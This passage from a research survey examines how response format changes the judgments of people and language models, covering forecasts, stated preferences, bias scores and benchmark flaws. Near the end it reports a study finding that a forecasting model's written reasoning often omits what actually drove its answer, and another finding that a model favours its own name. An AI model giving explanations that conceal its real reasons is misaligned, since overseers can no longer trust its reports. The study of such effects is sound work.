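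The proposal also fits some choices better than others. It might explain why someone chooses a jacket that suits her self-image but rates a plainer one higher for quality. It does little to explain why she would choose a P bet, since neither bet has much to do with who she is. In earlier work with gambles, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. The important difference for gambles was therefore between pricing and other kinds of response, rather than between choosing and evaluating.

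### Whether either answer is correct

Unlike forecasts, which can be checked against what happened, stated preferences usually have no outside standard to show which answer was right. This also limits what researchers can learn by comparing a language model's choices with its ratings.

If one option is better in every respect, choosing the other is a mistake. Researchers can also create a correct answer by telling participants in advance what each good will pay them, as Shubatt and Yang did in some of their experiments, and then check who chose the most valuable one. But a person can reasonably prefer either a P bet or a $ bet when their average values are equal.

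Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to persuade 11 of the 14 students in their third experiment to remove their reversals. For those who resisted, the experimenter described a "money pump". Someone with the final prices in the transcript would buy the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet, which he preferred, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about the money pump, and two refused. The money pump is a reason to change one of the answers, but not a reason to change the price rather than the choice.

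Researchers disagree about why the two answers differ. Some economists treat choices as the better measure and conclude that valuations are biased. Many psychologists think people construct a preference when asked for one, so a different question can produce a different preference. One student said that his assessment of a $ bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". If he was right, he may have had no single value for the bet for either question to measure.

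## Predictions and probabilities from language models

No published study appears to have repeated Park and colleagues' comparison on language models by varying which outcome is desirable and asking for both predictions and likelihood judgements. Some researchers have told models what to hope for but asked only for probabilities. Others have given a model the same case in several formats without making any outcome more desirable. It is therefore unknown how much desirability bias in language models differs between predictions and likelihood judgements, although both kinds of study offer clues about what might affect the difference.

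### Telling a model what to hope for

Researchers can't offer a model a real reward, so they usually describe a person with something at stake and have the model answer as that person. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, did this in four settings: drawing a ball from an urn, a hurricane, an American football game, and quidditch, the fictional sport in Harry Potter. They supplied a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, said it came from either 100 or 10,000 simulations, and asked how likely a particular outcome was. A model unaffected by the stakes should repeat the supplied figure.

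The outcome had one of five levels of desirability, from highly undesirable to highly desirable. Some prompts gave the model no role, some told it to imagine being in the situation, and some assigned it a character, such as a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. The researchers ran every combination ten times on each of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

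Most answers stayed at the supplied probability. The clear exceptions came from sports scenarios in which the model played a character and the supplied probability was 50%. In football, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 66.5% for a desirable outcome and 40.0% for a highly undesirable one. In quidditch, DeepSeek V3 averaged 62.5% and 33.0%, respectively. No model showed this pattern in the urn scenario, where models often calculated the answer explicitly.

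When the supplied probability was 75%, DeepSeek V3's estimates for highly undesirable outcomes averaged 26%. That is almost exactly the 25% chance of the opposite outcome, so the model may have been giving the probability of the wrong outcome rather than showing wishful thinking.

The ten answers in each condition were also very similar. The confidence intervals for Claude's football answers imply a standard deviation of about 4 points. If those answers had been split at 50%, nearly all would have counted as predictions that the outcome would happen when it was desirable, and almost none when it was highly undesirable. The desirability effect would have been close to 100 points, although the averages differ by only 26.5. Repeated runs of one model vary much less than the opinions of a crowd, so the 50% threshold alone could make the effect of format look much larger.

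The narrow intervals also measure variation only across repeated answers to the same prompt. They show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered this football question consistently, but not that its forecasts for other games would be equally optimistic.

In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella used the urn again with ten models. They told some models to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide the answer, and in one condition they added "You feel really hopeful about the outcome." With this addition, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 61.5% for highly desirable outcomes and 38.5% for highly undesirable ones, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 65.7% and 35.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking showed a smaller difference. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5 also went above 50% when the outcome didn't matter to the character. These models seem to have been portraying a hopeful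 person, as the prompt requested, so their answers are weak evidence about how desirability affects forecasts without such a request. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a different test of optimism, in which models estimate how likely a good or bad situation is for themselves and for an abstract person. This test also uses only likelihood judgements, on an 11-point percentage scale. Because the test changes who faces the situation, a difference between the two estimates might reflect a reasonable belief that a language model's circumstances are unusual.

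Attempts to reproduce people's motivated reasoning about politics have had little success. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of how party loyalty and other motives affect opinions. Across the conditions of each study, no model's average answers correlated strongly with people's; the highest correlation was .53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and most were much lower. For 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, the researchers could not make the comparison because too many answers were missing.

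Several of the original studies relied on people's loyalty to their political party, but the models in the main experiments were not assigned one. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democratic respondents where the original results were divided by party, but this does not give a model a loyalty that the materials could trigger. The studies also measured opinions and the perceived strength of arguments, so they provide no direct evidence about forecasts.

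### The same case in sixteen forms

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared many response formats without varying desirability. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case. For three of them, it gave a probability as a number, a point on a verbal scale or one of five ranges. For the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote to eliminate a player.

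Twelve of the decision questions came in matched sets of three. One question in a set offered a bet that won r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. By the same reasoning as for the oil explorers' unequal penalties, the bet is worth taking when the event's probability p satisfies

p > 1 / (r + 1).

If r is 2, the threshold is one third. The second question included an instruction to act whenever the probability exceeded one third, and the third included a statement that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. A consistent model that maximizes expected points should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three questions.

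Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one hidden number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could explain all 16 answers apart from noise. They estimated this number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's stated percentage alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers.

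Weaker models used less consistent thresholds across wordings and often required a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came much closer to using the same threshold in every version.

These results suggest that a capable model's percentages and decisions will usually agree when it has no stake in the outcome, which makes it easier to notice if a preference for one outcome makes them differ. But decisions can also differ from predictions for good reason. Someone who thinks a player has a 40% chance of being the werewolf might reasonably vote to eliminate him while predicting that he is innocent.

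The prompts in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) are closer to the two questions in the sports experiments. One prompt asks for the probability of an event on a scale from 1 to 10, and the other asks whether the event will occur, "Yes" or "No". For the second, the confidence score comes from the model's token probabilities. The two prompts differ in wording, number of possible answers and method of measurement, so a difference between their scores would not show which of these caused it.

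### OptimismBench and the missing points

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism by asking about success and failure separately. Their main test has 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, business and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate request, the probability that the student does not pass. The two percentages should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama define the score, which they call Skew, as

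Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A positive score counts as optimistic and a negative score as pessimistic. GPT-5.4, for example, gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, so its score for that pair was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8.

The average scores below come from 5 to 10 runs of each question. Every average differed significantly from zero.

| Developer | Average Skew |
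|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Opus 4.6 −5.1, Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |

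Fourteen of the 16 models therefore count as optimistic. But removing the brackets from the formula gives

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping them leaves it unchanged. A model that gives success 80% and failure 40% scores +20, and so does one that gives success 40% and failure 80%. The score also can't detect wishful thinking when the two answers add up to 100%. A forecaster who answers 80% and 20% when the evidence supports 60% and 40% scores zero.

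For six models, Cho and Koshiyama also report the two averages separately, from a smaller set of runs.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

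Three of the five models with positive scores rated failure as more likely than success on average. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic only because their estimates for failure were high. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers, but still classify it as optimistic. The separate averages don't show whether any model is optimistic either, because nobody knows how often the people in these invented scenarios would succeed.

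Desire is therefore a poor explanation for the scores. A tendency to agree with whatever outcome the question mentions would raise both answers and produce a positive score without any preference for success. Negation could also affect the scores, because the bad outcome is usually the good one with "not" added, as in "passes" and "does not pass". Asking whether a student "fails" or "does not fail" would help separate a model's response to bad outcomes from its response to negative sentences.

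Cho and Koshiyama also changed "a person" to "you" or "your friend" and found differences of less than 2 points in the two models they tested. They conclude that a tendency to please the user does not explain the bias. If they measured the difference in Skew, though, this check has the same weakness, because a model that raised a friend's chance of success by 10 points and lowered the chance of failure by 10 would get the same score.

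The bias disappeared in 15 control questions that stated the probability, such as an admissions rate of 25%. A model can answer 25% for admission and subtract that from 100% for rejection, so its answers add up without it judging the applicant. The control shows that the models can handle complementary probabilities when they have a number to start from. In the main scenarios, they have to estimate each probability separately, and the second request doesn't include the first answer.

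Further training after a model has learned to predict text also affects the score. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 "base" models, which lacked this training, with the chat versions developed from them. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs. It rose by 53.5 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 2.8 points in the one Mistral pair.

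This is good evidence that post-training changes how a model's two answers add up, but not that it makes a model more hopeful. The change didn't always bring the sum closer to 100. Qwen3-14B's sum went from 16.1 points above 100 to 0.1 below, while Qwen3-1.7B's went from 12.4 below to 21.4 below. The researchers could get usable answers from only about 60% of the replies from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from the Mistral base model.

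In a pilot with seven models, the sign of the score depended on what the models rated. All seven had positive scores when rating the importance of opportunities and risks, but six had negative scores when rating how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. Cho and Koshiyama take this as evidence that a model's bias depends on the task. However, the scores are hard to compare because such ratings need not add up to 100, since a business decision can involve both a large opportunity and a large risk.

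### Asking for five estimates instead of one

Jhang (2026) found that averaging several estimates from a language model does not always reduce bias in its judgments. The paper, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared asking for a single answer with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. In one example, a model read about a keen hiker and birdwatcher and judged how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked directly, and when asked for five estimates it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

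Jhang preregistered 45 tests of several kinds of bias across five model configurations, and 11 gave statistically reliable results after accounting for missing answers. At most five of those 11 compared asking for one estimate with asking for five. The largest effect was on questions that revealed an outcome and then asked for its probability, where the right answer is close to 100%. On these questions, asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

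A later experiment measured the effect of requesting weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Requesting weights increased errors by 2.75 points on probability problems and by 2.05 points on problems with positive or negative wording. It also widened the gap between answers to the positive and negative versions by 3.88 points. For any one set of estimates, using the weights instead of a simple average changed these figures by less than 0.1 point, so the request evidently led the models to produce different estimates. Hu and Simmons's participants likewise did not become less overconfident when they had to divide their probability among many ranges.

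In Jhang's results, four configurations gave more coherent answers when one request covered several related probabilities. A combination of two events can't be more likely than either event alone. The models' estimate for the combination, relative to one of its parts, was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when they judged them in separate requests than when they judged them together. Asking about success and failure in a single request might similarly bring many OptimismBench scores closer to zero.

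This is a single-author preprint, and none of its experiments assigned models a desired outcome. One experiment did test whether labelling an option as the status quo or the default made models rate it as more likely to be the better choice, but found no reliable effects.

### Stated confidence and token probability

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the probability a language model assigns to an answer's tokens depends heavily on the text before the answer. This complicates using the probability of the words "Team A" as a more direct measure of the model's belief than the percentage it writes. Kim and Kang used factual questions and gave each answer a token score, the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, an answer with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

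Five models first gave a best guess and a probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each guess and its stated probability fixed and measured the token score in different contexts. The same answers had an average token score of 0.15 when they followed only the question, and 0.73 when they followed the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

The context also affected which measure looked better. The table shows averages over five models and four sets of questions. The ranking column gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

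| Measure | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The stated probability ranked answers better than the first token score but worse than the second. The two token scores had almost the same average calibration error because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The scores were usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context changed whether the stated probability or the token score was better calibrated.

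Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Telling the model to give a short guess, without mentioning probability, removed the stated probability's advantage in ranking. This instruction probably makes the model less likely to begin with other words, which would raise the answer's probability without raising the model's confidence in the fact. Forecasts that allow only "Yes" or "No" may be less affected.

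Suppose a model predicts "Team A" but puts the team's chance at 45%. The token probability of "Team A" may not show which answer reflects the model's belief, because it is measured after a particular question and could differ after another.

### Forecasts that precede the reasoning

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that the reasoning a model writes out before giving a forecast can be a poor guide to what influenced the answer. A reader therefore may not be able to tell from this text whether a wish or a change of wording had an effect. They studied Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained to forecast news events by naming an outcome and stating its confidence in it. Some of the researchers work for Eternis, which made the model.

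The researchers tested how much the reasoning contributed by forcing the model to answer before it had written any. The model usually predicted the same outcome, with the same confidence, as it did after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. Skipping it on questions where the early answers had already settled could cut the generated text by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy.

They also removed news articles from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning didn't change. When they inserted misleading articles instead, the written reasoning left out their influence in only 2.9% of cases. A probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), tracked changes in the forecast much better than the written reasoning did. Probes also estimated the chance that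 a forecast was right with less calibration error than the model's stated confidence.

Reasoning seems to play a larger role in Smolin and Wilder's results. They had two other models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the percentages for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But that share doesn't show how large the variation was. If a model's answers for a case range only from 60% to 66%, reasoning could account for half of the variation while barely changing the forecast. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right.

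If a forecast is mostly settled before the reasoning begins, changing "will" to "more likely" could alter the answer with no sign of this in the explanation. An explanation that doesn't mention a desired outcome is therefore weak evidence that the outcome's desirability had no effect.

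## Stated preferences of language models, asked as choices and as ratings

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between options or to rate each one separately, for instance by how likely it would be to pick that option. If procedure invariance held for models, a model would choose the option it rated highest. Most studies of models' preferences use only one of these formats, and their results can still depend on details of the format, such as which option comes first and whether the model may decline to choose.

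### Turning A-or-B answers into a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 models using forced choices. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model was told to reply with only "A" or "B".

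The researchers presented pairs in both orders, sampled several replies, and pooled the counts. If a model picked the parrot in 14 of 20 replies, it would have a 70% preference for the parrot over the other outcome. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². In each comparison, the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

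P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the same function as in the earlier model of a crowd's predictions. If both variances are 1, a 70% preference implies a gap of 0.74 between the average utilities, and a 90% preference implies a gap of 1.81. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues used an algorithm to select the most informative ones and estimated all the utilities together.

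The utility scale measures how consistently a model chooses one option over another, which may differ from how strongly it prefers that option. Someone who only slightly prefers tea to coffee but orders tea every time would have a large gap in utility between the two. Researchers estimate the utilities from the model's choices rather than asking the model to rate the options.

Larger models' choices fitted a single scale better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z but also z to x. The probability of a cycle was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

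This is good evidence that the large models' choices are consistent with each other, but it does not show that ratings would put the outcomes in the same order. Answers can be consistent within each format and still conflict between formats, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found with choices and prices.

### What averaging the two orders hides

Suppose a model always answers "A". If it is asked ten times with the parrot as option A and ten times with the parrot as option B, it picks the parrot every time in the first order and never in the second. The pooled count is 10 out of 20, so the formula gives both outcomes the same utility and the model appears indifferent. A model that picked an outcome at random each time would have about the same pooled count. The separate counts for each order would distinguish the two models.

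A weaker habit of answering "A" makes a firm preference look mild. Suppose a model prefers the parrot but answers "A" automatically in a share b of its replies. It picks the parrot every time when the parrot is option A, and in 1 − b of its replies when the parrot is option B. Averaged over the two orders, it picks the parrot in 1 − b/2 of its replies, which is 90% when b is 20% and 70% when b is 60%. The estimated gap in utility falls from 1.81 to 0.74, even though the preference is equally firm in both cases.

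A habit of answering "A" can't explain the decisive preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models, because they averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options. To reach a pooled preference of 90%, a model must pick the same outcome at least 80% of the time in each order.

The order effect varies greatly between models. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between baby names, numbers and fictional cities. They presented 200 pairs of each kind in both orders, using 50 wordings of the question. The table shows how often each model picked the name or number that came first.

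| Model | Names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51% | 48% |

A model that chose the same name in both orders would pick the first-listed name once in each pair of questions, for a rate of 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82% of the time, so it must have switched names in at least 64% of pairs when the order changed. A rate near 50% doesn't prove consistency, because a model could favour the first position for some pairs and the second for others. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no order effect for names but picked the first-listed city only 39% of the time.

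The wording of the question also affected the models' stated preferences. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say which of two names it would "put first", it overwhelmingly picked the one that came first alphabetically, possibly because it interpreted the question as one about sorting. Other effects are harder to explain, such as the unusual results from "Please identify your preferred option", which seems to be a direct request for what the researchers wanted to know. Reversing the options balances their positions but doesn't remove the effect of wording, so a preference measured with one question may not hold for a close paraphrase.

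Some of the bias may come from the letters instead of the positions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found a stronger bias towards particular letters than towards positions, and that the favoured letter differed between models. On four-option questions, LLaMA-30B picked A most often, while GPT-3.5-Turbo picked C. Swapping two outcomes while keeping the labels A and B in place balances both biases, since each outcome appears once with each letter and once in each position.

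### When a model may decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. In one version, the model had to pick a value. In the other, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". With these options available, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model.

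The researchers also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which two actions reflected different values, and inferred each model's priorities from the actions it chose. They call these revealed preferences, although the models were still answering questions about imagined situations. For each model, they then calculated the correlation between the ranking of the 16 values from the abstract comparisons and the ranking from the dilemmas.

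| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
| May be neutral | Must choose | Markedly higher |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama-3.1-405B, allowing neutral answers such as "Depends" in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation between stated values and choices from about 0.2 to 0.7. The same model's stated values could therefore appear to match its choices poorly or well, depending on the response format.

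Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings because they thought keeping them would create too many ties, but this can distort a ranking. Suppose a model answers "Depends" in 14 of the 15 comparisons involving privacy and picks privacy in the other. Privacy then wins 100% of the comparisons that count, so it ranks above truthfulness even if truthfulness won 12 of its 15 comparisons and lost the other 3. If each neutral answer counted as half a win, privacy would score only 53%, against 80% for truthfulness.

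The ranking can also rest on very little data. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 95% of them, only six pairs remain, and these can include at most 12 of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model just below that limit would have almost no basis for a ranking. The low correlations in the last row of the table may mostly reflect a lack of decisive answers, so they are weak evidence that models choose against their stated values.

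The increase in correlation in the second row could have two causes. Forced answers to close comparisons may be partly noise, such as a habit of picking the first option, and removing them leaves a cleaner measure of preference. But leaving out neutral answers also removes the comparisons on which stated and revealed preferences are most likely to disagree. Recalculating the forced-choice ranking using only the pairs that received a decisive answer when neutral answers were allowed would help separate these explanations. If the correlation rose as much, the choice of pairs would account for the increase.

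Models' forced choices in the dilemmas agreed fairly well with their decisive stated preferences, even though many models answered neutrally when they could. A model that says "Depends" may therefore still lean consistently towards one side, and its forced answer is not necessarily arbitrary. Earlier findings conflict. According to Didenko and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became close to random after correction for order and label effects, while Kabir and colleagues found that patterns of cultural values grew stronger without a fixed set of answers.

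"Equal Preference" also differs in meaning from "Depends", which suggests that one value might matter more once the circumstances are known. A model that answers "Depends" could have firm preferences in every particular case. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future measures account for neutral answers instead of discarding them.

### Choosing a response and rating how likely it is

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, used both a choice and a likelihood rating for the same situations. Emotional labour is the effort of managing the feelings one shows to others. Saim and Jiang wanted to know which of three strategies a model would choose when playing a character:

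- Surface acting means showing a different emotion while the original feeling remains.
- Deep acting means changing the feeling itself, for example by seeing the situation differently.
- Genuine expression means showing the feeling as it is.

The study included 500 situations, each with one response for every strategy. In one, a person is being bullied at work while a newer coworker watches. The person can give a short laugh with shaking hands, calm down and answer in an even voice, or tell the bullies in a breaking voice to stop. The model played 50 fictional characters and picked the response it "would most naturally choose" as each one. Its instructions described each character's personality with 40 scores, such as one for how relaxed or tense the character was.

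To check whether the three-way choice had shaped the results, Saim and Jiang ran all 500 situations again with GPT-5.4 playing the same 50 characters, but had it rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was to adopt each strategy. The table shows how strongly three personality traits correlated with how often the model chose each strategy and with the strategy's average rating. A positive number means characters with more of the trait favoured the strategy more, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

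| Trait | Strategy | Choice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Surface acting | −0.45* | −0.28* |
| Conscientiousness | Deep acting | +0.60* | +0.63* |
| Conscientiousness | Genuine expression | −0.57* | −0.52* |
| Emotional stability | Surface acting | −0.35* | −0.37* |
| Emotional stability | Deep acting | +0.52* | +0.50* |
| Emotional stability | Genuine expression | −0.52* | −0.50* |
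| Agreeableness | Surface acting | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| Agreeableness | Deep acting | +0.14 | +0.24 |
| Agreeableness | Genuine expression | −0.07 | +0.19 |

For conscientiousness and emotional stability, choices and ratings agree closely. The agreement is informative because the choices for each character must add up to 100%. A character who chooses deep acting more often must choose something else less often, which could create negative correlations for the other two strategies. The negative correlations remained in the ratings, where a model can call all three strategies likely. Results for the other traits were weaker. Four of the 15 correlations in the full comparison changed sign between formats, including two for agreeableness, but none of the four was significant in either format.

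However, these correlations compare characters with one another, so they do not show whether the model preferred the same strategy in both formats. In the choice format, GPT-5.4 picked deep acting 98% of the time as Tuvok, a highly conscientious character from *Star Trek: Voyager*, and 35% of the time as Ava Coleman, a much less conscientious character from *Abbott Elementary*. If it rated deep acting at 4.5 for Tuvok and 3.5 for Coleman, subtracting 2 points from every character's rating would give Tuvok 2.5 and Coleman 1.5. The correlation with conscientiousness would stay the same, but the model would now rate deep acting as unlikely for both of them.

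The format could therefore change how much the model favoured a strategy overall without affecting the results in the table. A more direct test would count how often, for the same character and situation, the model chose the strategy it rated highest.

The agreement is also weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 prefers when it isn't playing a character. In a separate test with 50 of the situations and no assigned personality, it chose deep acting 68% of the time. With the personality scores but no character names, the figure fell to 37%. Saim and Jiang collected ratings only for the characters, so their results show that the model portrays a conscientious person similarly in both formats, but not whether its default preference stays the same when the format changes.

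Even if the two formats had produced different results, the cause would have been hard to identify. The choice required the model to compare three responses, while the ratings let it judge each strategy separately. The wording also changed, from what the character would choose to how likely it was to adopt a strategy. As in the sports experiments, separating these effects would require a version that changed only the comparison or only the wording.

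### A ranking of models that depends on the format

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) found much larger differences between models. They tested three small models on 360 questions about short passages, each involving a man and a woman or a boy and a girl. Only some of the passages gave enough information to answer the question.

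In one passage, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 12B wrote "The boy" when it could answer freely, but chose "Undetermined" when given three options. It also strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths.

The researchers scored each model from −100, if every answer went against a gender stereotype, to +100, if every answer supported one. For passages without enough information to answer the question, the score also depended on how often the model gave an answer other than "unknown". They averaged the multiple-choice results over all six orders of the options and the ratings over ten versions of an agreement scale.

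| Passage | Model | Multiple choice | Agreement rating | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough information | Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Not enough information | Llama 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Not enough information | Gemma 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |
| Enough information | Mistral 7B | +8.3 | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| Enough information | Llama 8B | +6.6 | +6.2 | −0.3 |
| Enough information | Gemma 12B | −0.3 | +5.0 | +0.3 |

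When passages lacked enough information to answer the question, the ranking of models by bias reversed completely between multiple choice and free text, with Mistral going from most biased to least biased. Ratings gave the same order as multiple choice for these passages, though the scores were much lower. When the passage contained the answer, the order changed between multiple choice and ratings, with Mistral moving from first to last. Some gaps between models are too small to support a firm ranking, such as the 0.7 points between Mistral and Llama in multiple choice when the passage lacked the information.

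Mistral's score fell in free text mainly because it declined to answer more often. It correctly treated the answer as unknown 97.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in multiple choice. Multiple choice also included "unknown" as an option, so permission to abstain can't alone explain the difference. Listing two people as possible answers may have made the model more likely to pick one.

The low scores for ratings are also misleading. Gemma's average was close to zero, but about a quarter of its ratings leaned strongly towards a stereotype, and equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled them out. These ratings don't necessarily reflect strong opposing views, because each question produced one statement about the male character and another about the female one. A model that strongly rejected both because the passage supported neither would receive one extreme score in each direction.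 OptimismBench has a similar problem because it also combines answers to separate questions that a model may not have treated as alternatives.

The order of the options also had a large effect. On questions that used labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's multiple-choice score ranged from +7.4 to +30.7 depending on the order. This 23-point range is larger than the 16.5-point difference between its average multiple-choice and free-text scores on the same questions. A researcher who used only one order could therefore have exaggerated the effect of the format or nearly missed it.

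These questions concern what a model infers about other people, not what it prefers. In a second test, Merzlyakova and colleagues used 158 survey questions about gender and measured how far each model's answers were from those of the American public. Mistral was closest to the public and Gemma furthest with multiple choice, but the order reversed with ratings. This reversal was between a choice and a rating, though the method of calculating the distance may have contributed to it.

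The researchers had models rate a statement based on each possible answer, then rescaled the average ratings to add up to 100%. Suppose a model rates four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2 on a five-point scale. The rescaled figures are 37.5%, 25%, 25% and 12.5%, which could resemble a divided public. If the same model had to choose, it might pick the first answer every time, giving 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Its ratings would look much more like the public's answers than its choices would, even though its order of preference was the same. All three models came closer to the public with ratings, and the researchers attribute part of this to the calculation.

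Rankings of models can be quite stable when the format stays the same. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option questions about cultural values and found that the models kept roughly the same order across topics and assigned roles, even when their scores changed by more than a fifth of the scale. Because every question had two options, the study doesn't show whether rankings are also stable with ratings or free text. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be less sensitive to the format.

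### Preferences for a model's own name

Studies of whether models favour themselves have also used both choices and ratings. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) began with a word-association task. The model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of the names after each word. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT, by linking it to good words or the rival to bad ones. A figure of 50% means no preference.

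| Setting | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Programming interface, no identity given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Programming interface, told it is ChatGPT | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Programming interface, told it is the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The preference matched whichever identity the researchers assigned. When accessed through the programming interface without instructions, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, which may explain why it showed no preference there. Telling it to be neutral and unbiased reduced the effect only slightly. Lehr and colleagues take this as evidence against role-playing, although a model playing a role could also fail to follow such an instruction.

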